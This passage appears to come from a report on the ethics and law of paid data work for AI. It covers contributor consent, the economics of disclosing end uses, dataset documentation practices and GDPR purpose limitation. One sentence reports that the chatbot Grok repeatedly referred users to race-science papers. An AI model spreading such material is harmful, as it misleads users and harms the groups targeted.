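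A tiny effect can also add up when a system runs constantly. If one person's photographs changed the result of one face search in ten million, a city that runs a million searches a day would get a different result about once every ten days. The real effect could be larger, smaller or zero, and nobody could measure it.

If a contributor refuses, the platform will often recruit someone else, so one refusal protects hardly anybody. This does not make knowing participation innocent, since the replacement could offer the same excuse. But a contributor who carries on is far less to blame than the people who commissioned the work, who could have stopped the whole project.

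Pistilli and Trevelin warn that responsibility becomes diffuse when one company obtains consent, another trains the model and a third deploys it. Each can say that the harm happened elsewhere. Responsibility is easier to assign if it depends on what each party knows and is able to find out. By that standard, the client and the deployer bear the most responsibility, the platform slightly less and the contributor by far the least.

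Contributors may still feel terrible. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver feels a different regret from a bystander's, and most people would think less of him if he didn't. Kinyua's colleagues may be feeling something similar, which is reasonable and doesn't prove they are guilty.

### Poverty and choice

Contributors can also know enough to object and still need the money. The Bengaluru tailor who said that wearing the camera "doesn't feel okay" accepted the work. Adam Coy, the actor who called his avatar deal "decent money for little work", also accepted, but unlike the tailor, he sounds like someone who could comfortably have refused.

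Consent can be valid even when a person agrees out of need. The Venezuelan who could earn a month's minimum wage from half an hour of selfies had a good reason to accept, and a ban on such work would have left him poorer. Alan Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that a deal can be voluntary and leave both sides better off but still be unfair because one side takes advantage of the other's weak position. This fits much of the selfie trade, where someone who sells photos of themselves for a few dollars may understand that their face could end up in a fake.

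Low pay and easy recruitment are therefore poor evidence that contributors don't mind how their data is used. Poverty also makes disclosure less useful, since a warning helps only contributors who can afford to act on it, for example by taking another task.

### The price of not knowing

In an invented example of how secrecy affects workers and clients, a worker can choose among twenty tasks. Each pays $2 and takes effort the worker values at $1, so each is worth doing if the worker doesn't object to its use. The worker objects so strongly to the use of one task that they would need $30 beyond the $1 for effort to accept it.

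If the worker knows that one task in twenty is objectionable but not which one, each task has an expected cost of $1 plus a twentieth of the $30 objection, or $2.50. That is more than the pay, so the worker refuses all twenty. If the platform discloses the end uses, the worker does the nineteen unobjectionable tasks. If the objection were only $10, the expected cost of each task without disclosure would be $1.50, and the worker would do all twenty.

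| Objection | End use disclosed? | Tasks done | Worker's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | No | 0 | $0 |
| $30 | Yes | 19 | $19 |
| $10 | No | 20 | $10 |
| $10 | Yes | 19 | $19 |

Disclosure can therefore raise or lower the supply of work, depending here on whether the worker's objection is above or below $20. The worker gains from disclosure in both cases. The nineteen harmless clients gain or break even, and the objectionable client never gains, since it would have to pay an informed worker $31 or $11 instead of $2. Secrecy lets that client get labour cheaply because the worker cannot tell it apart from the others.

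The example uses the reservation wage, which is the smallest wage a worker will accept. *The Labor Economics of Paid Crowdsourcing* (Horton and Chilton, 2010) estimated a median of $1.38 an hour on Amazon Mechanical Turk. It also found that some workers keep going until they reach a round total. A worker who is $2 short of their target might accept a task they would refuse if they followed the example's arithmetic. Poor workers will also put a lower price on the same objection because they need each dollar more, so the worker with the $10 objection may care just as much as the one with the $30 objection.

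The least realistic assumption is that the worker knows how likely a harmful use is. Contributors who never imagine a harmful use behave as if the risk were zero, so telling them about an objectionable use can only make them less willing to contribute. Platforms that fear losing workers may be assuming, perhaps correctly, that most of their contributors have never considered the risk.

Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, tested how people respond when a client discloses a purpose they like. They hired 2,471 people in the United States and India through Mechanical Turk to mark cells in medical images. They told one group, chosen at random, that the work would help researchers identify tumour cells. They gave a second group no purpose and asked it to mark "objects of interest". They told a third group that its labels would be thrown away.

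Of the workers who were told about the tumours, 80.6 per cent labelled at least one image, compared with 76.2 per cent of those given no explanation and 72.3 per cent of those who expected their work to be thrown away. The difference between the last two groups was borderline significant. Knowing about the tumours also made people more likely to label five or more images (46 per cent against 37), with no significant change in accuracy. One worker wrote, "I felt it was a privilege to work on something so important".

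The result supports disclosure by clients with a good cause, but it does not show how many people would leave if a client disclosed a military purpose. It also suggests that people who get no explanation assume something harmless. One worker in the group without an explanation "assumed the 'objects' were cells".

The experiment was itself a case of blind collection. The pictures were ten lookalikes made in Photoshop, and the workers did not know that the real purpose was to measure their effort. Nobody was harmed, but the workers who felt privileged to help could not check what the client told them.

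An honest description of how data will be used can also affect whether people donate it. Chen and Pino (2026), in *Me Among Us*, invited 24 graduate students to donate their calendar data to their institute. Seven of the eight who saw their data compared with other students' agreed, but only three of the eight who saw it merged into a picture of the whole institute did. With so few students, the difference could be chance. If the difference is real, a platform that discloses the end use can still raise or lower acceptance by how it presents that use.

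### People who never agreed to anything

Contributors can give up their own claims but not those of other people, some of whom appear in the data. The man who slipped on the ice in Moscow had no say in whether strangers labelled his fall, and neither did the girls in the dance class. ABCD parents agreed on behalf of children who are now adults. Companies could in principle ask such people for permission, though this would be very difficult with street video.

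Nobody can get consent in advance from the people a system will later be used on, because nobody knows who they are. The race-science papers harm Black Americans who had no connection with the brain study. According to McIntire, posts based on the papers have had millions of views, and in January 2026 the chatbot Grok referred users to the research more than two dozen times. The group also needed white children's data for comparison, so a white family may have helped produce claims about other people's children. A consent form that predicted these uses would have let that family refuse, but it would not have given them the right to consent for everyone else.

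Better disclosure therefore protects third parties only when contributors share those parties' interests. Somebody who approves of Moscow's cameras and knows exactly what the photos are for can give valid consent, but the police may still stop Julia Scherbakova on the way to her daughter's nursery.

Requiring consent from everyone a technology might affect would be unreasonable. Pedestrians never agreed to cars, but speed limits, driving tests and liability for accidents protect them. These rules bind drivers regardless of what the workers who built the car knew. For face recognition, the equivalent would be rules on who may search for whom, and on what grounds. Such rules could protect Scherbakova even if no contributor knew how their data would be used.

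## What dataset documentation records, and who reads it

Dataset documentation is a written record of how somebody made a dataset, what it holds, and what people should and should not use it for. Researchers have proposed standard forms for it since 2018, mainly because developers were training models on data they knew little about. The same record might also help contributors. If the terms they accepted stay attached to their data, a buyer who gets it through several other companies can still read them. Contributors who see the record can also learn how the dataset's maker expects people to use it.

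### What the forms ask

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) takes its idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Its datasheet has about 50 questions, from why the dataset was made to how it will be maintained after release. It covers who paid for the dataset, who collected the data and how much those people earned.

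If the data is about people, the maker must also answer the question "Did the individuals in question consent to the collection and use of their data?" A maker who says yes should reproduce the exact wording people agreed to and say whether those people had "a mechanism to revoke their consent in the future or for certain uses". A later question is "Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?"

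An early version of the datasheet form put the legal and ethical questions in their own section. When Gebru and colleagues tried it with product teams at two large technology companies, the teams tended to avoid that section, so the researchers spread the questions through the rest of the form. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced questions about legal compliance with factual ones that a company can answer without judging its own conduct.

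Data statements, a form of documentation for language data that Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018, describe the people who spoke, wrote or labelled the data, including their native language. *Data Cards* (2022) offers a template that opens with a summary of at most 200 words and lists the dataset's publishers separately from its owners. CrowdWorkSheets (2022) covers annotation by crowdworkers, including how the dataset's maker chose them, what they earned and how they could contact the maker. Of these forms, it describes contributors in the most detail, but the maker still fills it in.

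Software cannot easily search answers written as prose. Croissant, a newer standard, puts them into fixed fields that a program can read, and the dataset-sharing sites Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML support it. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) works with 30 of its fields. Ten describe basics such as the name, creator and licence, and the other 20 are "responsible AI" fields for matters such as how the maker collected the data, its limitations and its intended uses. None of the 20 is specifically for consent, though a maker could mention it when describing how they collected the data. A developer can therefore filter datasets by licence but not by whether contributors can withdraw.

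### A datasheet for an invented selfie collection

Suppose a platform collects 200,000 photographs from 4,000 people before it has a buyer, then sells copies to anyone who pays. A year later, its staff fill in a datasheet truthfully. A shortened version follows.

| Question | The platform's answer | What the platform cannot say |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you make the dataset? | To train software to recognise faces as they age | Nothing missing |
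| How much did you pay contributors? | $8 each | Nothing missing |
| What did contributors consent to? | Use by the platform and its customers "to develop AI" | Who the later customers will be |
| Can they revoke their consent? | Yes, and the platform will delete its own copy | Whether buyers will delete theirs |
| Have you analysed the impact on contributors? | Yes, for the theft of the files | The impact of uses it does not know about |
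| What have people used the dataset for? | One buyer checks bank customers' identities | What the other two buyers do |
| What else could people use it for? | Any face recognition, including police searches | Which of these uses will happen |
| What should nobody use it for? | Covert surveillance | Whether a buyer does so anyway |

The platform can describe everything it did itself but very little of what its customers do. Two of the gaps exist only because buyers have not told the platform something they know, and it could close these by making disclosure a condition of sale. Nobody can yet name future customers. Gebru and colleagues accept that dataset makers cannot anticipate every use or misuse.

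A contributor who read this sheet before uploading would still learn much more than they would from the phrase "to develop AI", notably that the photos could help police search for faces. But the platform wrote the sheet a year after collecting the photos, and on the day of the upload the row on existing uses would have been empty.

Answers in actual datasheets can be much less detailed. The datasheet for the face dataset in *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) says that others could use the pictures to train face recognition systems and reduce their bias. Its answer to the next question, whether anything about the dataset might lead to unfair treatment or other harm in future uses, is "No." That may be an honest judgement, but a reader cannot tell which uses the makers considered. Gebru and colleagues had worded their questions to discourage one-word answers.

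### How much dataset makers write down

Early studies found that dataset makers described what their data contained but said little about the people in it. In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, first published in 2023, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets on four sites. Ninety-five pages described tasks people had already used the dataset for and 62 recommended uses, but only two named uses to avoid. Of the 38 datasets about people, two included any information about consent, and none included an analysis of the possible impact on those people.

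On Hugging Face, uploaders document their datasets on a page called a "dataset card". *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined the site as it stood in March 2023 and found that only 7,433 of its 24,065 datasets, or 30.9 per cent, had a card with any content. But these datasets accounted for 95 per cent of downloads.

Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86 per cent had all five recommended sections filled in, compared with 7.9 per cent of those with no downloads. But even in the top 100, the section on social impact, bias and limitations made up just 2.1 per cent of the text. *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024) found that most cards from the 10,000 most downloaded datasets, collected later in 2023, were incomplete.

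*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) counted 554,300 datasets on Hugging Face, about 23 times as many as in the earlier study. Only 12.9 per cent had a label for their intended task, and 10.2 per cent for the languages they contained. These labels are not full cards, so the figures do not show that documentation got worse, but they do suggest that most uploaders skip optional questions, even easy ones.

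Datasets with a research paper are better documented. Arda and colleagues examined 602 such papers, mostly for heavily downloaded datasets, and found information for an average of 64 per cent of the 30 Croissant fields. More than 90 per cent of the papers discussed intended uses and limitations, but fewer than 25 per cent said when the data was collected. These figures are approximate because an AI model extracted the information and people checked it for only 102 papers. A statement of limitations may cover only technical faults, such as too few speakers of one dialect, without saying how the data should not be used.

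Conferences put the most pressure on researchers to write more documentation. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires anyone who submits a dataset in 2026 to include a Croissant file with the responsible-AI fields. The rule has some force because researchers need publications. In a survey after the 2025 conference, 16 per cent of authors in the datasets track reported difficulties with submission, mainly in hosting their data and generating Croissant files.

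Arda and colleagues hope to reduce this work by having AI models draft the fields from a dataset's paper. The models they tested did worst on long answers that combine information from several parts of a paper, which are common among the responsible-AI fields. Gebru and colleagues opposed automation because they wanted makers to read the questions before collecting anything, while they could still change the collection in response to an awkward question about consent. Having a model fill in the form afterwards removes that opportunity, and the model cannot fill in what contributors agreed to if the paper omits it.

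All these counts and rules concern published datasets. Clickworker's selfie order and Appen's telephone conversations went to paying clients, and no conference reviewed them. The available evidence on companies is qualitative and gives little reason to expect better documentation. In *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets*, Miceli, Yang and colleagues conclude that industry decisions about producing training images remain widely undocumented.

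### Withdrawn face datasets that stayed in use

Even a thorough record has an effect only if it stays with the data and people act on it. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) traced three datasets through 946 research papers. DukeMTMC was video of people on Duke University's campus, MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's large collection of face photographs, and Labeled Faces in the Wild, released in 2007, was a standard test of whether software can tell that two photos show the same person. Few of the people pictured had chosen to supply data, but copies of selfies that people were paid for could spread in the same way.

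The makers of DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M withdrew them in April 2019, after an investigation criticised how they had collected the pictures and what others were doing with them. Peng and colleagues then sampled about a fifth of the papers that cited these datasets or datasets derived from them. In the sampled papers from 2020, they found 73 uses of DukeMTMC data and 54 of MS-Celeb-1M data. If the sample was representative, researchers used data from the withdrawn datasets more than 600 times that year.

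Most of this use went through derived datasets, which other people had made by copying, cropping or relabelling the originals. Deleting the originals did not affect these copies. *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, by Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, reports an earlier count of 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data after its withdrawal, at least 116 of them through derived datasets.

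A derived dataset can also serve a different purpose from the original. Researchers built DukeMTMC to test software that tracks several people across several cameras. Somebody else used its annotations to cut out each person and make DukeMTMC-ReID, which tests whether software recognises the same person in different footage, an ability useful for surveillance. A program could do the cutting, so this took far less work than filming and labelling a new crowd. Of the 41 derived datasets and models that Peng and colleagues examined, 21 made a new application possible. Seven added labels, such as gender, race or "attractiveness".

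When Microsoft took down the MS-Celeb-1M website, the dataset's licence disappeared too, but the pictures were still available on a file-sharing service. Microsoft told reporters that "the research challenge is over", which gave researchers no reason to avoid the data. One of the creators of DukeMTMC, another withdrawn dataset, apologised for breaking the university's research rules, but no official notice gave this explanation. Of 21 online collections of models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, only three repeated its restriction to non-commercial research.

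A well-meaning researcher could have downloaded a derived dataset without learning that the original had been withdrawn. Citations rarely helped, since only 6 of 60 sampled papers linked to the data they used or gave another way to find it.

Labeled Faces in the Wild shows a different problem, because its use changed even though it stayed online. In 2010 the best software was right about 84.5 per cent of the time, so the test had little commercial value. By 2021 the figure was 99.9 per cent and companies were advertising their scores. Commercial systems produced 3 of the 38 results added to its website before 2014 and 41 of the 49 added after 2016. In 2019 the creators added a disclaimer that a good result did not show a system was suitable for any commercial purpose. Gebru and colleagues wrote one of their two sample datasheets for this dataset, but more than a decade after its release.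 Anyone writing a datasheet in 2007 would have had to predict how good the technology would become.

Peng and colleagues could count only people who used the data, so their study does not show how many others read about the withdrawal and chose something else. It also does not test whether a good datasheet would have reduced the misuse, and it reveals little about companies that never publish. Still, it is strong evidence that a warning on the original download page is not enough. The researchers recommend storing documentation where it will outlast the data, requiring permission for new kinds of derived datasets, and deciding on access requests individually when the risks are high. *TEDI* (2025), a checklist for comparing documentation, covers whether a dataset's makers describe how to remove a person's record and how they will retire the dataset.

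### Who the record is for

Gebru and colleagues name two main audiences for datasheets, the people who create datasets and the people who use them. They say datasheets may also be valuable to individuals whose data is included. The information therefore goes with the data, from the platform to the model developer. Contributors want to know what the developer does with their data, but no standard form requires developers to tell contributors about the resulting product.

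Contributors could read a published datasheet if they knew which dataset contained their work. Someone who filmed videos for "Spoofy Doo" would have to connect that nickname with the name the client gave the finished collection, which the client may never have published.

The answers on consent are also more useful to the buyer than to the contributor. A company that buys selfies wants proof that the people pictured agreed, in case one of them complains. The buyer gets that proof from a sheet with the line "all contributors signed a release", but the contributor learns nothing new from it.

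*Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (van Miltenburg, 2025) reports a survey that asked researchers who build text-generating systems how to deal with harmful uses. Only 23 people answered, and one suggestion was to require a data statement for each model. This would mostly help people who examine models. They could see which recordings a system learned from, but the people who made the recordings still wouldn't know who uses the system.

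Model cards, which document trained models, come closer to the end use. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 of them on Hugging Face and found that about 60 mentioned uses outside the model's intended scope, compared with two in a hundred download pages that named uses to avoid, though the samples and years differ. Developers may find it easier to say what a model is unsuitable for. But to consult the right card, contributors would first need to know which model their work went into.

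### Documentation made with data workers

Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Documenting Data Production Processes*, tried to design records that would also serve the workers who produce the data. Over two and a half years they conducted 33 interviews and five workshops with two outsourcing companies. One was Alamo, whose workers had photographed and altered identity documents. The other was a Bulgarian company the researchers call Action Data, which by then passed most of its work to people in Syria.

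Alamo already kept an internal website, the Wiki, with a page for each project. The company had meant it to help workers learn, but its content increasingly depended on what clients wanted. Sole, who led a team of labellers, asked, "who am I doing this for?" Managers restricted access to some pages because clients wanted confidentiality, and some workers did not know they could read the others.

Action Data had drafted forms for the scope of a project, the finished dataset and a review afterwards. Participants in its workshops agreed that the forms dealt only with managers and clients. The forms were also in English, which most of the Syrian workers could not read.

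One workshop included a client, a team from a Nordic university building a system to raise the alarm when somebody fell into a harbour. The Syrian workers had labelled people and vehicles in the team's thermal security-camera footage. The researchers asked the team to imagine being the labellers and write down what they would need to know. The team wrote many questions about categories, difficult cases and precision. The actual labellers added two subjects the team had missed, their pay and whether the data might harm the people in it.

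Workers at both companies wanted the record to include an answer to "What is the data going to be used for?" and a description of the product their work would train. Action Data's workers suggested asking clients for a written promise not to use personal or sensitive data for harmful purposes. A promise would be much more useful than a description because somebody could hold the client to it, although the workers would need a way to discover a breach. It would have mattered in the harbour project because a surveillance company could use the same labels.

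The workshops do not show that these changes are practical. Alamo repeatedly declined to invite a client and did not allow a session without managers, so its workers may have held back. Action Data's workers did meet without managers. They talked mainly about earning a living wage, and the most important item in any record for them was how much the project paid. The workers who asked for the end use had been invited to discuss documentation. Workshops would also be much harder to run on platforms that hire thousands of strangers for a few minutes each.

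Workers can also write the record themselves. Data Workers' Inquiry pays data workers for two to four months to research their own workplaces, and publishes the results. In *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*, the project's founder, Miceli, describes an earlier encounter with young Syrian refugees in Bulgaria who were labelling satellite images for drones. Accounts like these can reveal uses that no datasheet mentions. But they depend on workers who are already organised, and usually appear after the work is done.

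### Which causes documentation can address

Documentation helps most when data is resold. If the record stays with the data, each new buyer can read what contributors agreed to, and a buyer who ignores those terms cannot claim not to have known them. But copies are easily separated from the record, as happened with the withdrawn face datasets, and contributors still do not learn who the new buyers are.

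When a platform does not know the end use, a form can give it a routine reason to ask the client. Action Data already had clients agree to a written scope of work before a project began, and a platform could add questions about the product and its intended users to such a form. It could then show contributors the answers in their own language before they upload anything. A client could still hide a use, but a blank beside "intended use" would show contributors that the client had declined to answer.

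If nobody has decided how a dataset will be used, the limits its maker writes down help only when a contract makes them binding, such as a licence that restricts uses. Otherwise a buyer may ignore them.

Documentation does little to preserve information about where data came from, which is lost during training. Gebru and colleagues did not intend datasheets to track provenance. A developer that kept the datasheet for every dataset it trained on could tell contributors whether their dataset was among them, but contributors would have to rely on the developer's willingness to answer or on a law that requires a summary of training data.

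## Purpose limitation in data protection law

Data protection law can bind the buyer of a dataset, whereas a datasheet that rules out covert surveillance does not. The law's main defence against unexpected uses is purpose limitation, the rule that an organisation that collects personal data for one stated purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. The best-known version is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied throughout the European Union since May 2018. Similar rules exist elsewhere because most of the world's privacy laws share the same core principles, as *Open Data, Privacy, and Fair Information Principles* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Gray and van Eechoud, 2015) explains.

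Purpose limitation covers only personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. A selfie, a recorded phone call and a passport photo all qualify. The boxes that Victor drew around elbows in Nairobi reveal little about him, so annotators get less protection from it than people who supply their own faces or voices.

### The rule and its five factors

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires companies to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it later in ways incompatible with those purposes.

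The first part applies at upload, when the platform must already have a purpose and must tell the contributor what it is. European regulators wrote in 2013, about the same wording in an earlier law, that phrases such as "marketing purposes" or "future research" would usually be too vague without more detail. Neon's terms for reselling phone calls look just as vague.

The second part applies when plans change. A company that wants to use the data for something new can ask the people concerned for fresh consent, or it can rely on a specific law that permits the use. Otherwise it must show that the new purpose is compatible with the old one. Article 6(4) lists five factors to consider:

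1. any link between the two purposes
2. the context of the collection, especially the relationship between the person and the company
3. the nature of the data, including whether it is especially sensitive
4. the possible consequences for the people in the data
5. safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes

The GDPR's list of factors for judging whether a new use of data is compatible with the original purpose is not exhaustive and assigns them no weights. In a 2022 ruling about Digi, a Hungarian internet provider, the EU Court of Justice explained that the factors reflect the need for a "concrete, logical and sufficiently close link" between the original purpose and the later use. Digi had copied customers' details into a test database to repair a fault. The Court found such a link because customers need a working service, but held that Digi could not keep the copy for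 longer than the tests and repairs required.

### Selfies sold for street surveillance

Suppose a German platform pays 4,000 people for selfies "to improve face login", so that phones and banking apps recognise their owners more reliably. A year later, two companies offer to buy the collection. One checks the identities of people who open bank accounts, and the other makes street cameras that compare passers-by with a police watchlist.

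| Factor | Sale to the identity checker | Sale to the surveillance company |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Close, since both confirm that a willing user is who they claim to be | Weak, since the cameras look for people who have not asked for recognition |
| Context | Contributors expected to help people log in to things | Nothing about a login project suggests police cameras |
| Nature of the data | Faces, which people cannot change | The same |
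| Consequences for contributors | Small if the files stay secure | Small for most, larger for those who live among the cameras |
| Safeguards | A contract can limit the buyer to identity checks | A contract can keep contributors' faces off the watchlist, but the purpose stays the same |

The first sale would probably pass the compatibility test. The second should fail, mainly because of the first two factors. The seller's best argument would be that Article 6(4) mentions consequences for the people in the data, and the cameras will not search for the contributors, whose faces only help to train the software. The passers-by stopped by police will mostly be other people. The test therefore gives little weight to the harm that makes this sale controversial, and a regulator would have to rely on what contributors could reasonably expect.

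The outcome also depends heavily on how the original purpose was worded. If the platform had bought the selfies "to develop face recognition", the surveillance company could argue that it was using them for that same purpose and that no compatibility test was necessary. A regulator could reject this argument only by finding the original purpose too vague.

The test does not help the many platforms that ask contributors for consent. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, considers that a company that relied on consent for one purpose needs new consent for another. The table matters most for platforms that rely on a different legal ground, such as their contract with the contributor. A platform that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

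### Faces, voices and research

Article 9 sets stricter conditions for biometric data that a company processes to identify a person. Processing it is illegal unless an exception applies, and the only exception that suits a data market is explicit consent to specified purposes. A photograph becomes biometric data in this sense only when software turns it into a description of the face that can single out the person.

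Developers who train face recognition on selfies compute such descriptions, but they could argue that they do it to improve a model and have no interest in who the contributors are. That argument is fairly convincing for software that detects smiles but weaker for face matching, where the aim is to tell people apart. If Article 9 applies, the surveillance company in the example needs explicit consent from each of the 4,000 contributors, even if the two purposes are compatible.

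Under Article 5(1)(b), later use for scientific research counts as compatible with the original purpose if the researchers apply safeguards, such as replacing names with codes. Research is interpreted broadly in the GDPR's introductory notes, and includes technological development and privately funded work. The surveillance company might therefore describe its training as research. It would have a harder time describing the sale of cameras to a city that way, but by then it would already have used the selfies for training. For biometric data the exception is narrower, because Article 9 also requires an EU or national law that permits the research.

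Open datasets fit purpose limitation badly even when everyone involved means well. Common Voice lets anyone download its volunteers' recordings. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, writing about government data, argue that releasing personal data for unrestricted reuse breaches the principle of specifying a purpose. As a compromise, they propose releasing some datasets with limits on who can have them or what they can be used for. This would suit speech collections too, but it would give up some of the openness that attracts volunteers.

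### Contributors in Kenya and India

The GDPR can protect people who have never been to Europe. It applies if a platform collects data as part of the activities of an establishment in the EU, such as a company or a branch, regardless of the contributor's nationality or where they live. Clickworker is a German company, so a Kenyan or an Indian who uploads selfies to it has the same rights under the GDPR as a German.

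A platform with no EU establishment must comply with the GDPR only if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. An American platform that hires someone in Chennai for an American client does neither. If the client is a French company that decides what data to collect and why, it is the controller, the legal term for whoever makes those decisions, and must comply wherever the contributors live.

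People whose data is sold outside the EU get some added protection. A European platform that sells selfies to a buyer abroad often has to use a standard contract written by the European Commission. The contract limits the buyer to the purposes named in an annex, and the people pictured can enforce most of its terms themselves. A Kenyan contributor could in principle enforce the contract against an American developer, but would first have to find out which developer had the photographs.

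Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* that any organisation processing personal data that flows into or out of the EU must comply with the GDPR, wherever the people concerned live. Article 3, which defines the law's territorial scope, does not list such data flows as a ground for applying it, although other articles set conditions on data that leaves the EU. The companies they tested had European connections in any case. Teleperformance has its headquarters in Paris, and Sama, based in San Francisco, has an office in the Netherlands.

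### What a contributor may learn

When a platform collects personal data, it must tell the contributor who it is, what the data is for and who will receive it. It may describe recipients by category, so "companies that develop identity software" can be enough at upload.

Contributors can later use Article 15 to get access to their data and information about it, including "the recipients or categories of recipient". An Austrian asked the country's postal service, Österreichische Post, who had received his data. The company named only types of customer, such as advertisers, IT companies, charities and political parties. In January 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that people who ask are entitled to the actual names, unless the company cannot identify the recipients or shows that the request is clearly unfounded or excessive.

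This ruling undermines much of the secrecy around clients, because a European contributor whose selfies went to a client can demand the client's name. A confidentiality clause between platform and client is not one of the Court's exceptions. The GDPR's introductory notes mention trade secrets, but add that protecting them should not lead a company to refuse all information.

Under Article 14, a company that buys or otherwise gets personal data from somebody else must also normally tell the people concerned within a month who it is, what it will do with the data and where the data came from. This would remove much of the uncertainty that resale causes. But the duty does not apply if informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and a buyer who holds 4,000 faces identified only by code numbers has no email addresses for the people shown. The platform has the addresses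 and could forward a message with almost no effort.

The September 2025 ruling in *EDPS v SRB* both strengthened and weakened the contributor's position. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a Spanish bank's shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, without having told the contributors that it might. The Court held that a personal opinion is information about its author, and that the Board should have told people about Deloitte when it collected their comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

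But the Court also held that coded data is not always personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way of finding out whose it is. If a platform sends a client transcripts marked "speaker 4127", the platform must list the client as a recipient, even though the GDPR, including purpose limitation, may not apply to the client. Clients who buy images of faces will find it harder to use this argument, because anyone can put a face into a search engine.

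The Court's reasoning about opinions may help some annotators. A person who picks the better of two chatbot answers is giving an opinion, and the platform knows who gave it. Under that reasoning, a European annotator could ask which companies received their choices.

### Workers who asked for their data

Between November 2024 and March 2025, five African content moderators, three formerly at Teleperformance and two from Sama, used the right of access to request their records. Tighanimine and colleagues helped them, partly out of interest in what the companies would send. Teleperformance required an online form that could not handle two kinds of request at once, and in one case it sent a broken link. Sama accepted requests by email and sent much more data, but it left a page out of one worker's non-disclosure agreement and sent the full document only after a second request.

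Four of the five obtained a contract or a letter setting out their terms of employment, but these documents described the work poorly. Teleperformance had called one moderator a "customer service representative", and a Sama document on the scope of the job never used the words "content moderation". One worker was told when hired that the job was only translation. Five requests are too few to show how companies usually respond, and the answers from Sama and Teleperformance do not prove that the GDPR required them to reply. The right itself is limited to records about the worker, so even complete files would not have revealed what a client did with the worker's decisions.

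A larger dispute began on 27 October 2026, when the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI over Outlier, its platform where people write prompts and rate chatbot answers. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) reports more than 900,000 people on Outlier. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) explains that companies with a main office in the EU usually deal with one lead regulator. Scale has no main office there, so noyb filed each complaint in the country where the worker lives, with two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands.

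The workers allege that Outlier let tracking tools from companies such as TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook run while they worked. If that is true, an advertising network may have known more about some projects than the workers did. Lisa Steinfeld Leiser, a lawyer at noyb, asked, "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?" The workers also allege that Outlier made them repeat face checks by an outside firm, Persona. Four of them say they asked for their data and got no answer.

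Scale told Reuters that the claims in the complaints are "unfounded and inaccurate", according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). Scale says that it discloses its practices and requires consent, and that its tools verify identities, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and ensure correct payment. No regulator has ruled on the complaints.

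*The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) compares this reply with Outlier's published policies. The March 2026 privacy policy discloses that Scale may share personal information with social media and advertising networks for marketing. This supports Scale's claim that it disclosed the practice, but leaves open whether marketing is compatible with running a workplace. On some projects, a screen recording tool takes a picture of the worker's screen about once a minute. According to the notice about this tool, Scale does not rely on consent for the recording. Workers may refuse it, but then cannot do paid sessions on those projects. The notice covers only this tool, and Scale may well ask for consent to others.

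Scale also told Reuters that it does not sell contributors' personal data or use it to train customers' models. This is reassuring about selfies and identity cards but less informative about the answers and ratings that customers pay for. If an opinion is personal data, as the Court held in the Deloitte case, some of those answers and ratings may be personal data too.

Chatbot users can contribute data without meaning to. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. The contractors do not see usernames, but a summary above the conversation sometimes shows what the user has discussed before and where they may live. OpenAI runs the conversations through software that removes personal details and acknowledges that some get through. Some users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote. A person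 who works with the conversations doubted that users "would imagine some contractor somewhere" was analysing them.

When Cox asked OpenAI where it tells users that contractors may read their conversations, it did not at first answer, but after publication it pointed to a help page. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, applies the Deloitte ruling and concludes that OpenAI owed users this information when it collected the conversations, regardless of what the contractors could work out about them. That seems right about the timing, but the ruling does not settle whether a help page or a general reference to service providers is enough.

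### When the data becomes a model

Discussions of AI and purpose limitation often start with reuse. Funta and Kohlenz point out in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR* that customer records are rarely collected to train models, but companies later want to use them for that. Paid contributors' data, by contrast, is collected for AI from the start, so "AI development" accurately describes its purpose but leaves out almost everything they might object to.

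Even a precise purpose may stop limiting how data is used after a model is trained on it, because the GDPR does not cover anonymous models. Under the European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024, a trained model is anonymous only if the chances of extracting personal data about people in the training set, and of getting such data through ordinary questions to the model, even by accident, are both insignificant. Regulators must judge this case by case, considering every method that someone is reasonably likely to use.

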